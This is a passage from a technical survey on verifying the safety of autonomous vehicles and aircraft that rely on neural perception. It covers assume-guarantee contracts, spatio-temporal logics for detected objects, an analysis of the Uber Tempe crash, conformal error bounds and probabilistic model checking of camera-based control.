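Large systems have many components between the camera and the brakes, and engineers need to divide the permitted error among them. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, present a tool that calculates with contracts. In Pacti, a contract is a pair (A, G), where A describes what a component may assume about its surroundings and G what it guarantees in return. The tool offers four main operations:

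- Composition computes the contract of a system from the contracts of its parts.
- Refinement tests whether one contract is at least as strict as another.
- Merging combines requirements from different viewpoints, such as accuracy and timing.
- The quotient computes the contract of a missing part from the system's contract and the contracts of the other parts.

Suppose the braking proof holds if the distance is overstated by at most 3 metres, and a tracker between the detector and the controller can add up to 1 metre of error. The quotient is then the detector's contract, which allows it to overstate the distance by at most 2 metres. Calculating this by hand becomes unreliable with dozens of components and several variables. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) applies the tool to aerospace design.

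Pacti can't derive the lane contract above from a steering model, because it works with linear inequalities, while steering involves sines and tangents. It also can't compose two components that feed each other if their assumptions depend on the signals they exchange, so it can't directly handle the loop between camera and controller. It is better suited to dividing an error allowance that another method has proved sufficient. According to Mitra and colleagues, users can also set a minimum probability for the system's guarantee, and Pacti then computes how often the perception component may confuse one class with another.

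### Changing the controller to fit the errors

There may be no contract because the controller is too sensitive to estimation errors. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, therefore adjust the controller and the description of the errors together. They start with a simple model that maps each true state to a set of possible estimates, and search for controller settings that are safe with that model. They then run this controller with the real perception software in a simulator and look for a violation. If they find one, they add the estimates from that run to the error model and search for a controller again.

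The error model in this approach can stay small because it doesn't have to describe errors that the controller already tolerates. Ghosh and colleagues applied the approach to lane keeping with conventional image processing and to automatic braking with a neural network. For both, they found controllers that the second program could not make fail.

Mitra and colleagues describe the resulting error models as over-approximations that support formal guarantees. Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, say they do not aim for guaranteed over-approximations, and their procedure reports success when a fixed number of attempts produces no violation. At best, the controller is proven safe for the error model, and it is only tested against the real perception software.

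### The objection that nobody can prove conformance

No method in this section proves that the perception system conforms to its contract, because there is no formal definition of which images can arise in a given state. A sceptic can argue that contracts only move the hard part of the problem into a condition nobody can check.

Astorga and colleagues accept that conformance "cannot be formally proven" and propose extensive testing instead, with field images, with synthetic images of rare events, and on test tracks where instruments record the true state. They argue that a contract makes these tests more informative. A tester with a contract can check the estimate from each image separately, and the result applies to every speed for which the solver proved the contract correct, whereas a tester without one can observe only whether the car stayed in its lane on that drive. In one of their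 examples, LaneNet detected two lanes on a three-lane road, so the car, which was in the rightmost lane, behaved as if it were in the left one. At low speed the invariant held and the drive looked safe, but the same estimate would have broken the invariant at higher speed. Checking the estimate against the contract reveals the error at any speed.

This defence is sound for speed, but Astorga and colleagues extend it to wet roads, where it is weaker. A contract can allow for a wet road's effect on steering. But water also reflects light and changes the camera image, so a good estimate on a dry road is little evidence that the network would produce a good one on a wet road.

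Such changes can be large. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that the taxiing network correctly identified one combination of offset and heading 475 times in bright images and 125 times in dark ones. It confused that combination with another 39 times in bright images and 765 times in dark ones. A contract that the network satisfies in daylight may therefore be useless at dusk, even though the correctness proof is unaffected. Li and colleagues likewise limit DaRePC's guarantee to deployments in which states and conditions occur with the same frequencies as in the samples.

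*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) notes that engineers have well-developed methods for testing whether a component has a property, but that extending them soundly to contracts is still an open problem. Statistics can bound the fraction of estimates that violate M, but the theorems require that fraction to be zero.

The objection is therefore right that contracts don't yield an unconditional proof of safety. But they replace an untestable claim, such as "the network understands the road", with a testable one, such as "ŷ is between 0 and 8.5 metres when y is 0.85". A failed test also identifies a state, a condition and an error that engineers can work on.

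How strongly a successful test supports a contract depends on where the contract came from. If it was fitted to a network's estimates, it agrees with those estimates by construction, so only images not used in the fitting provide evidence. A contract derived from the controller alone can be tested on any labelled images and still applies after the network is retrained, but the network is less likely to satisfy it. Neither kind can be checked directly in normal operation because the true state is unknown, although *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract in reverse to infer which true states are compatible with an estimate.

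## Writing requirements over detected objects and over time

A contract such as |ŷ − 5y| ≤ 4.25 compares one reported number with one true number at one moment. An object detector instead returns a list of boxes for each image, each with a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The number of boxes can change from one image to the next, so there is no fixed vector ŝ to compare with s. A tracker then gives each box an identifier that should stay with the same object across images. Some dangerous errors appear only over several images, such as a box that vanishes and returns, or a class that keeps changing.

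### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the car's record of how it had classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
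| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed the object's class, it discarded the object's tracking history, and without a history it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. By the time the software predicted a collision, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and needed almost 27 metres to stop at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s². At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car had been about 50 metres away and would have needed about 28 metres to stop.

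The woman was on the list of detected objects from 5.6 seconds before impact, so a contract that limited only position error could have held the whole time. Radar supplied her first classification and lidar (laser ranging) the others. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. But a camera-based detector can also switch between classifications, and the requirement that would rule this out is the same for any sensor.

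A stable class alone would not have been enough. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the object would travel along the next lane whenever it was classified as "vehicle" or "bicycle" for more than one reading in a row. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes. This makes the planner tolerate an unstable class, which is an alternative to writing a requirement that forbids one.

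### From signals to objects and regions

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a common language for requirements on numbers that change over time. Its basic statements compare signals with constants. The operator □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment from now on", and a subscript limits the period. The requirement that the camera never overstates a distance by more than 3 metres becomes □(d̂ − d ≤ 3). A weaker version allows larger errors if they end within half a second:

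□(d̂ − d > 3 → ◇[0, 0.5] (d̂ − d ≤ 3)).

In STL, an engineer has to name every signal in advance. As Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) point out in *PerceMon*, the engineer can create separate signals for a fixed number of objects, but not for a number that changes from image to image. STL also has no way to compare objects in different images.

Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, fills both gaps. The quantifier ∀i means "for every object i in the current image", and ∃i means "for at least one". Writing ∀i@x also freezes the current moment under the name x. From then on, τ − x is the time that has passed and F − x is the number of images that have passed, while C(i) and P(i) remain the class and confidence that object i had at moment x. For example,

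□ ∀i@x. □ ∀j. ((j = i ∧ τ − x ≤ 2) → P(j) ≥ 0.9 P(i))

means that no object's confidence falls by more than a tenth within two seconds. Here j = i means that the two identifiers are the same.

TQTL formulas can refer to a box's coordinates but cannot express properties of the area it covers. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, therefore add regions in their Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), where σ(i) is the region inside object i's box. A formula can intersect or unite regions, test whether the result is empty, and measure its area. It can require that an object's box overlaps its earlier position by at least 10%, which rules out objects jumping across the picture. It can also require that if a confidently detected object disappears away from the picture's edges, it was close to something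 that could hide it.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied this last requirement to KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives with human-made labels. They found that the labellers had marked cars as "largely occluded" inconsistently in 17 of its 21 labelled sequences. Labels like these often serve as ground truth, so the same formulas are useful for checking the reference data before anyone measures a detector against it.

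### One requirement in full

The Tempe crash suggests the requirement that a new object receives a class within one second and keeps it until it disappears. If class 0 stands for "not yet classified", Hekmatnejad and colleagues' formula is

□ ∀i@x. ((C(i) = 0 → Gets) ∧ (C(i) > 0 → Keeps))

with the two parts

- Gets: ◇(τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≥ 1 ∧ □ ∃j. (j = i ∧ C(j) > 0))
- Keeps: □ ∀k. ((F − x ≥ 1 ∧ k = i) → C(k) = C(i))

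An unclassified object must receive a class in a later image within one second and always have one from then on. A classified object must keep the same class in every later image in which it appears.

The first part is stricter than the English sentence. Because it contains □ ∃j, the object must be present in every image until the recording ends, so an object that receives a class and then drives out of view violates the formula. Replacing the last bracket with ∀j. (j = i → C(j) > 0) fixes this. Such mistakes are hard to see in a formula, but evaluating it by hand on a short recording is a good way to find them.

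Hekmatnejad and colleagues provide one, consisting of six KITTI images taken 0.04 seconds apart. A neural network called SqueezeDet supplied the boxes and classes, and they assigned the identifiers by hand:

| Image | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 | Object 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | car | cyclist | pedestrian | pedestrian | – |
| 1 | car | cyclist | pedestrian | – | – |
| 2 | car | pedestrian | pedestrian | – | – |
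| 3 | car | cyclist | pedestrian | car | pedestrian |
| 4 | car | pedestrian | – | – | – |
| 5 | car | cyclist | pedestrian | – | – |

The evaluation goes as follows:

1. Every object has a class from the start, so only "Keeps" matters.
2. At image 0, take i = 1. The frozen class is "car", and object 1 is a car in all later images, so "Keeps" is true.
3. Take i = 2. The frozen class is "cyclist". Image 1 agrees, but in image 2 the class is "pedestrian", so "Keeps" is false.
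4. The formula must hold for every object at every moment. One failure is enough, so the recording violates the requirement.

A more tolerant requirement could be that the class is correct in four out of five consecutive images. Object 2 also fails this requirement, because it is classified as a cyclist in only three of images 0 to 4 and three of images 1 to 5.

The box coordinates show that the object's class changes for different reasons. Between images 1 and 2, the box hardly moves (horizontally from pixels 493–699 to 511–724), so the detector reclassified the cyclist. In image 4, the box shrinks to 551–658, almost exactly where object 3 was in image 3, so the identifier has probably moved to a different box.

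Object 3 has the opposite problem. It is a pedestrian whenever it appears, so it satisfies "Keeps", but its box jumps from 522–632 in image 0 to 877–972 in image 1, where object 4 had been. The identifier has moved to another person. Only a requirement about regions detects this, because the two boxes don't overlap. Any formula that matches objects by identifier depends on the tracker keeping identifiers consistent. Hekmatnejad and colleagues make unique identifiers an explicit assumption, and suggest matching objects by class and overlapping boxes where that assumption fails, which makes the formulas more complicated.

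### The cost of checking

Checking an arbitrary STPL formula against a recording is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all formulas. The difficulty comes from nested freezes, where a formula stores one moment, then another, and compares both with the present. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a fragment in which no formula uses a variable inside the scope of a later freeze. The class requirement belongs to this fragment because it freezes only one moment.

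Without regions, the time to check a formula in this fragment grows at most in proportion to N^q × L², where L is the number of images, N the largest number of objects in an image, and q the number of nested object variables. This is polynomial for any given formula, but each extra nested variable can multiply the time by N. The class requirement has q = 2. Regions add a factor that depends on how the program stores them, and a poor storage method can make the time exponential again.

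Hekmatnejad and colleagues measured the following times on a laptop, using street scenes with up to 24 objects per image:

| Requirement | Nested object variables | Regions | 25 images | 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects stay inside a given rectangle | 1 | No | 0.002 s | 0.008 s |
| Some object moves right in the next image | 2 | No | 0.13 s | 11.3 s |
| Every object's box stays the same (with a freeze) | 2 | Yes | 1.25 s | 63.5 s |
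| Every object's box stays the same (without a freeze) | 1 | Yes | 0.006 s | 0.18 s |
| An object that disappears was hidden | 3 | Yes | 2.2 s | 46.9 s |

The two middle formulas about boxes express the same requirement, but one takes over 300 times as long on 200 images. The slow one stores each box and compares it with all later ones. The fast one computes the area the box covers in every image and the area it covers in at least one, then tests whether they are equal. At 25 images a second, 200 images last 8 seconds, so the slow version could not run in real time on a moving car.

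Balakrishnan and colleagues built PerceMon, a tool that checks formulas while the vehicle is running. It uses Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL), a close relative of STPL, and stores only as many images as the formula needs. They connected it to a driving simulator, a detector and a tracker, and monitored two requirements. The first was that a confidently detected object away from the picture's edges must have been in the previous image, and the second was that its box must overlap the previous one by at least 30%. With ten objects, checking each new image took about 0.0006 seconds. They report computing times but not how many detector failures the monitor caught, and PerceMon lacks the correctness proof of a certified monitor.

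The requirement that an object "keeps its class until it disappears" needs rewriting for this use. It refers to the whole future, so a monitor can find a violation but can never confirm that the requirement holds. A monitor can immediately check a backward-looking version, which requires each object to have the same class as in the previous image. However, this version misses an object that disappears and returns with a new class.

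### Requirements over learned concepts

Boxes and classes are too coarse to express some requirements, such as that a network should recognise trucks by their wheels. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) introduces a language called Con-spec for such requirements. Its basic statement compares how strongly two concepts are present in an image. For example, the formula predict(truck) → wheels > ears means that whenever the network predicts "truck", the image shows wheels more strongly than ears.

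No one has a formula over pixels for "wheels", so Mangal and colleagues use CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images with captions. CLIP turns both images and text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the contents are similar. The check has three steps:

1. CLIP embeds several captions for each concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and the average gives the concept a direction.
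2. A linear map, fitted to training images, translates the embeddings of the network under test into CLIP's embeddings. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between the translated embedding and the concept's direction.
3. A solver searches for an embedding that the network would label "truck" but in which "ears" is stronger than "wheels".

The last layer of the tested network, a ResNet-18 with 96.7% accuracy on ten classes, is linear too, so each search takes a few seconds at most. The solver searches only a region that spans the embeddings of known images, because most possible embeddings correspond to no meaningful image. For trucks and cars, regions that covered a whole class contained violations, and smaller regions contained milder ones. Three regions satisfied every specification, but each was a single point.

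Even a successful proof would hold only for "wheels" as CLIP and the linear map define it. In one example, the network misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the plane correctly when it processed the image directly, but classified the translated embedding as a ship, because the map had carried over the error that a specification should expose.

Con-spec applies to one image at a time. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces *Embedding Temporal Logic* (ETL), which combines embeddings with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An engineer supplies reference pictures of a situation, such as a gripper holding an object. The basic statement is true when the current image's embedding is within a distance r of the nearest reference embedding. In one example, the requirement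 was that the gripper never grasps the object, and r was 0.409. The distances to the "not grasped" pictures in four successive images were 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The monitor raised an alarm at the fourth image because its distance exceeded r.

The meaning of the statement therefore depends on the threshold r. One way to set r is to use recordings with known answers and maximise F1, which combines precision and recall into one score. The other is to use conformal prediction, which sets r high enough that the situation is recognised with a chosen probability in new recordings of the same kind. In a simulated driving task, conformal prediction raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

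With the threshold that maximises F1, Kapoor and colleagues report these scores:

| Test | ETL | Other monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car that must reach or avoid places | 0.80–0.85 | – |
| Simulated robot arms, average of three tasks | 0.817 | 0.790 and 0.751 |
| Recordings of real robot arms, five episodes | 0.813 | 0.390 |

The average for simulated arms includes a poor score of 0.593 on a block-sorting task. On the real recordings, the other monitor was Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model from 2024, so the large gap is weak evidence about current models. ETL got the order of events right in four of the five episodes. In the fifth, different phases of the task had similar embeddings.

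These scores are useful for raising alarms but hard to use in a control proof. A braking theorem requires a distance in metres, and "the image resembles this picture of an obstacle" doesn't provide one. To connect the two, someone would have to show a conformance claim about another neural network, namely that its embedding is close to the reference whenever the obstacle is within, say, 50 metres, in all the stated conditions.

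### Consistency and correctness

Formulas such as "Keeps" concern only the system's output, so engineers can check them without ground truth on every kilometre that a fleet drives. If the identifiers are right, a violation proves an error, since a cyclist cannot become a pedestrian in the 0.04 seconds between two images. Satisfying the formula doesn't prove that the labels are correct. A detector that labelled the woman in Tempe "vehicle" in every reading would have satisfied "Keeps".

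A detector that never reports anything would also satisfy the class requirement and both requirements monitored with PerceMon, because a condition on "every object in the image" is true when the list of objects is empty. Hekmatnejad and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the detector always detects objects, which is the assumption a safety proof most needs to have established.

A correctness formula also refers to the true objects, so engineers can evaluate it only where ground truth exists. STPL can express such formulas because its input can contain both the detector's output and the ground truth, although the published examples use one or the other. Only correctness formulas can serve as the perception half of a safety argument. Consistency formulas help engineers find failures and detect problems during operation.

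A proof can use the class requirement for moving objects if the class is also correct. Until an object is classified, the proof has to allow for every movement any class could make, including a pedestrian stepping into the road. At 20 m/s, the car travels 20 metres in the one second the requirement permits. The time limit should therefore come from the proof, which shows how long the car can safely wait for a class.

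### From missed images to braking distance

A bound on consecutive misses connects more directly to the braking proof. Suppose images arrive every h seconds and the detector may miss the obstacle in at most n images in a row. As long as the obstacle is ahead, the proof needs two things from the detector:

- □ ∀j. (j matches the obstacle → d̂(j) ≤ d + ε)
- □ x. ◇(F − x ≤ n ∧ ∃j. (j matches the obstacle))

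The first formula limits the error of every reported distance, and the second limits the gaps. Here x. freezes the current moment without choosing an object, and "matches" means the box belongs to the obstacle according to ground truth.

Two successive reports are then at most (n + 1)h seconds apart. In the braking theorem, the controller chooses an acceleration and keeps it for at most T seconds. Setting T = (n + 1)h makes each gap between reports a single cycle of the model, so the proof applies unchanged. With n = 5 and h = 0.1, T is 0.6 seconds, which gives the threshold of 49.8 metres calculated earlier for a car at 20 m/s.

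The same calculation can produce the requirement. If the detector is expected to work from 60 metres, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² and may accelerate at 2 m/s², then T can be at most 0.95 seconds. The detector may therefore miss eight images in a row but not nine. The count of missed images has to start at 60 metres, before the first detection, because the detector may miss all of the first eight.

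During a gap, the controller must keep the acceleration it had already set or brake fully, and it must not treat an empty list as a clear road. Any deliberate delay also uses up part of T. The Uber software suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, which is longer than the 0.95 seconds available here.

Without ground truth, counting identifiers that disappear is an unreliable way to count misses. One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' requirements uses a similar check, under which a newly detected object must also appear in the next two images. In the six KITTI images, object 4 violates this requirement although the person is still on the list as object 3, so the count includes a miss that didn't happen. The count also leaves out a real miss, because object 3 appears in images 0 to 3 without a break even though the box it started with has no counterpart in images 1 and 2.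 An obstacle that the detector misses from beginning to end is never counted either, because an object must be detected once before its identifier can disappear.

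## Estimating from data how often the requirement holds

Where ground truth exists, an engineer can count how often a vision system violates a requirement such as d̂ ≤ d + 3. The engineer can then choose an acceptable failure rate, use conformal prediction to find the error bound that the data support at that rate, and use the bound in a worst-case proof. Alternatively, the engineer can estimate the probability of every possible error and use a probabilistic model checker to compute the chance that the whole machine fails.

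### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a list of measured errors into a bound on the next error. In the "split" version, engineers train the network on one set of images and keep a separate calibration set of n images with ground truth. They then do the following:

1. Choose a risk α, such as 0.05.
2. Run the network on the calibration images and compute each error. For the braking rule, the error is d̂ − d.
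3. Sort the errors and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the bound, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

With 99 images and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error, and the next error stays within it with probability at least 95%. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors, provided that the new error is exchangeable with the calibration errors, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and at ranks 1 to 95 it is no larger than the bound. (Some runtime monitors use the same calculation to set their alarm thresholds.)

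If the 95th error is 2.4 metres, the braking rule can use ε = 2.4. But at ten images a second, a 5% risk per image means one violation every two seconds on average.

The 95% is also an average over cases. If 90% of the images are taken in daylight and 10% at dusk, the bound can hold in every daylight image and fail in half of the dusk ones. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) notes that a guarantee for each individual image is impossible without further assumptions. Engineers can calibrate separately for dusk if they have enough dusk images.

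The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. With 19 images and α = 0.05, the bound is the largest of the 19 errors. For about one in seven calibration sets (0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135), that bound covers less than 90% of future images. To be 95% confident that the largest error covers at least 95% of future images, an engineer needs 59 calibration images, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05.

### From one image to a whole run

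A safety proof requires the bound to hold at every step. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the total risk allowed is 5%. By the union bound, the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the chances for each step, so if the risk is split equally, each step is allowed 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The formula gives a finite bound only if (n+1) × 0.0005 is at least 1. Each run supplies one error for each step, so n is the number of runs, and the engineer needs at least 1,999. With exactly that many, the bound at each step is the largest error that occurred there, so a single unusual image can determine it.

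A method that needs less data records only the worst error in each run and treats it as one data point. For a 5% risk, 19 runs are enough. The errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. The 19 runs contain 1,900 images, but an engineer who treated these as independent samples would greatly overestimate the evidence, because a smear on the lens can spoil all 100 images in a run.

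The disadvantage is that the hardest moment of a run determines the bound for all of it.

### Bounds that depend on the state

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* avoids this by computing a separate bound for each region of the state space:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best candidates so far, divides the states into boxes. It favours small bounds where the machine spends most of its time, and gives extra weight to early steps because over-approximation accumulates from there.
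2. Each region i receives a share αᵢ of the total risk α.
3. For each calibration run, the program records the worst error in each region. Conformal prediction turns these into one bound per region.
4. A reachability tool computes worst-case reachable sets, using the bound for whichever region the machine is in.

The union bound now adds up the risks of regions instead of steps. If seven regions share a 5% risk equally, each region needs at least 139 runs that visit it. The whole run then stays inside the reachable sets with probability at least 95% over random starting states and errors. As with fitted contracts, the bounds must come from fresh runs that were not used to choose the regions.

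The camera benchmark is the car that has to climb out of a valley, known as the mountain car. The researchers simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps. They used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate and 2,000 to test. The comparison method optimises a separate bound for each time step:

| Task | Method | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
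| Mountain car (camera) | 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 h |
| Mountain car (camera) | 4 regions | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107 h |
| Mountain car (camera) | 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 h |
| Mountain car (camera) | Bounds by time step | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 h |
| Racing car (lidar) | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 h |
| Racing car (lidar) | Bounds by time step | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 h |

Using seven regions made the mountain car's reachable sets 21% smaller, but computing them took five times as long. For the racing car, a small model that uses no camera, the sets shrank by only 0.5%, and the proven distance from the walls rose by about 1 cm, to 21 cm.

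Regions add computing time because a reachable set that crosses a boundary splits into branches, and the tool has to follow each one. The researchers therefore merge similar branches. For the racing car, lowering the limit from 300 branches to 25 cut the time to 49 hours, but the proven distance from the walls fell to 9 centimetres.

The mountain car's network had trained on sharp images, while the images in the runs were blurred. The researchers call this a distribution shift. Conformal prediction allows any difference between training and calibration, and the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs. The guarantee fails if conditions change between calibration and operation, for example if the blur gets worse. It can also fail if someone changes the controller, because a different controller takes the car through different states.

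### Shields that allow for several possible states

A shield, like the filter in VSRL, removes unsafe actions from a controller's choices. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines a shield with a network that returns a set of possible states instead of one estimate. Conformal prediction makes the set large enough to contain the true state with probability at least 1 − α. For a single state, the shield permits an action if the best subsequent choices keep the chance of failure over the next few steps to at most λ. For a set, it permits only the actions that pass this test in every state.

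One test used a simulated robot following a taxiway, with five ranges of offset and three of heading. Raising 1 − α from 0.95 to 0.995 made failures rarer but the sets larger, so the robot got stuck more often because no action was safe in every state in the set. At 0.95, the robot completed its run more often than with an ordinary shield that uses only the network's single best estimate. At the higher levels, it completed fewer runs because it got stuck so often.

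The conformal guarantee applies only to the set of states for a new image, and that image must come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues also want a guarantee for each action, but they leave it to future work because the shield changes which positions the robot visits. They suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield running, recalibrating, and repeating the process.

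The paper's theorem for whole runs assumes perfect perception and a robot that never gets stuck. Under these assumptions, the chance of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value tested, this limit reaches 96% after 30 steps, so it is of little practical use even with perfect perception.

### Bounds for detected objects

An object detector has no single error to sort, because it can miss objects, misplace boxes and choose wrong classes in the same image. Andéol and colleagues therefore assign each image a loss L between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of true boxes that the predicted boxes fail to cover. They enlarge all predicted boxes by a margin m and choose the smallest m for which

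(L₁(m) + … + Lₙ(m) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the next image. The expected loss on that image is then at most α. The full method first sets the confidence threshold that decides which boxes to keep, then sets the margin and the number of classes to report for each box.

The experiment used 2,500 images from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, for calibration and another 2,500 for testing. The target average loss was 0.05 for location and 0.05 for class. With a detector called DETR, the measured losses were close to the target, with location losses between 0.045 and 0.051. A stricter loss led to much larger boxes. On a measure where 1 means no enlargement, boxes scored 1.58 when they had to contain whole objects and 1.06 when they only had to cover most of the objects' area.

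An average loss of 0.05 allows the detector to miss every object in 5% of images. One of the losses for the confidence threshold compares only the number of predicted boxes with the number of true ones, so a false detection can offset a missed pedestrian in the count.

A margin in pixels must also be converted to a distance before a braking proof can use it. Suppose a camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A point on the road d metres away then appears 1,500/d pixels below the horizon. If the bottom of the detected box is 25 pixels below the horizon, the reported distance is 1,500/25 = 60 metres. If the enlarged box extends 5 pixels lower and contains the true box, the object is at least 1,500/30 = 50 metres away. The 5-pixel margin therefore covers an overestimate of up to 10 metres at a reported distance of 60 metres, but only 2.7 metres at 30 metres.

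### From a confusion matrix to a chance of failure

A worst-case proof allows the largest permitted error at every step, even if such a sequence almost never occurs. Probabilistic model checking takes the likelihood of each error into account. It starts from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gave each estimate in each true state. Dividing each count by the total for its true state gives the probability of that estimate. The controller converts the estimate into a command, and the laws of motion determine the next state. The result is a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next state from the current one. A model checker such as PRISM can then compute the chance of reaching a failure state within a given number of steps.

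Take an aircraft that can be on the centreline or to one side of it, and suppose that tests with 1,000 images for each position give these counts:

| True position | Estimate | Images | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Centre | 960 | Centre |
| Centre | Left or right | 40 | One side |
| One side | Same side | 900 | Centre |
| One side | Centre | 80 | Same side |
| One side | Opposite side | 20 | Off the pavement |

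Starting from the centre, the aircraft has a 2.4% chance of leaving the pavement within 30 steps. But the dangerous error occurred in only 20 images, so the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 1.2% to 3.1%. Even if every other entry is exact, the chance of leaving the pavement could be from about 1.5% to 3.6%.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* makes this kind of calculation for TaxiNet, the taxiing network, and warns that probabilities taken directly from counts can be wrong by an arbitrary amount. It therefore uses the tool FACT, which treats every estimated probability in the chain as unknown. FACT takes the counts, a formula for the safety property and an error level δ, and computes an interval that contains the probability of staying safe with confidence 1 − δ, accounting for uncertainty in all the estimates.

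The interval does not account for errors that persist from one image to the next. A Markov chain of this kind draws a new estimate at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current true state. In the example, after a false estimate has pushed the aircraft to one side, the chance of another dangerous error in the next image is only 2%. But successive errors may share a cause, such as worn paint. If half of these errors persisted for one more image, the chance of leaving the pavement within 30 steps would rise from 2.4% to over 40%. A confusion matrix from images at random positions could be the same in both cases, so engineers should check recorded runs for persistent errors before trusting such a chain.

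### Separate models for separate conditions

Lighting is one common cause of persistent errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* reports that TaxiNet estimated the heading range correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half the images are dark, the pooled accuracy is about 73%, and treating all errors as independent gives a 0.16% chance of five wrong headings in a row. But if each run is entirely bright or entirely dark, and errors are independent only within a run, the chance is 2.1% in the dark and almost zero in bright light. The average is about 1%, nearly seven times the pooled estimate.

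The method therefore builds one confusion matrix and one Markov chain for each condition. A scenario is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. For each scenario, the program computes a summary (A, b). The vector b contains the chance of failure from each starting state, and the matrix A contains the probabilities of ending in each safe state. Two successive scenarios then have the summary

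(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The second term is the chance of failing in the first scenario plus the chance of surviving it and failing in the next. Suppose an aircraft has a 1% chance of failing in a bright stretch, a 95% chance of ending it at the centre and a 4% chance of ending it to one side. If the chance of failing in the dark stretch that follows is 5% from the centre and 20% from the side, the total chance of failure is 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.20, or about 6.6%.

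The program computes each summary once and can reuse it in any sequence. It can also find the worst starting distribution within stated limits, or the starting distributions that achieve an acceptable chance of failure. When nobody knows the order of conditions in advance, another rule gives an upper bound on the chance of failure that holds for any order and depends on the number of scenarios.

An expert has to list the conditions and supply data for each. If the list contains only "bright" and "dark", the bound doesn't cover rain. Errors that persist within a condition, such as those from a smear on the lens, remain a problem too.

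### Testing the model in a new environment

Peper and colleagues replace each probability in the chain with an interval, then calculate how likely it is that a new environment still fits those intervals. (The formal name for their model is an interval Markov decision process.) The guarantee uses three small numbers:

- α is the risk that the intervals from the original data miss the true error probabilities.
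- β is the highest chance of failure that a model checker finds for any probabilities inside the intervals.
- γ is the probability, given data from the new environment, that its error probabilities lie outside the intervals.

With confidence 1 − α, the machine succeeds in the original environment with probability at least 1 − β. In a new environment, the same bound holds with confidence 1 − γ. The engineer doesn't have to repeat the model checking, because only γ changes.

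To compute γ, the program divides the states into cells and starts with a uniform distribution over the possible combinations of error probabilities in each cell. It updates this distribution with the errors counted in the new environment, draws random samples from the result and calculates the fraction that lies outside the intervals. A new environment is more likely to fit wider intervals, but wider intervals also include worse cases in the model checking, so a smaller γ comes with a larger β.

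Peper and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that walks towards a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. In an unchanged environment, 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78. When they added a constant bias of 2.45 units or more to the estimates, 1 − γ fell to 0, and the agent reached its goal in at most about half of the runs. They left out smaller biases because they couldn't tell whether environments with those biases lay outside the model. The test therefore shows that the method detects large changes, but not whether it detects moderate ones.

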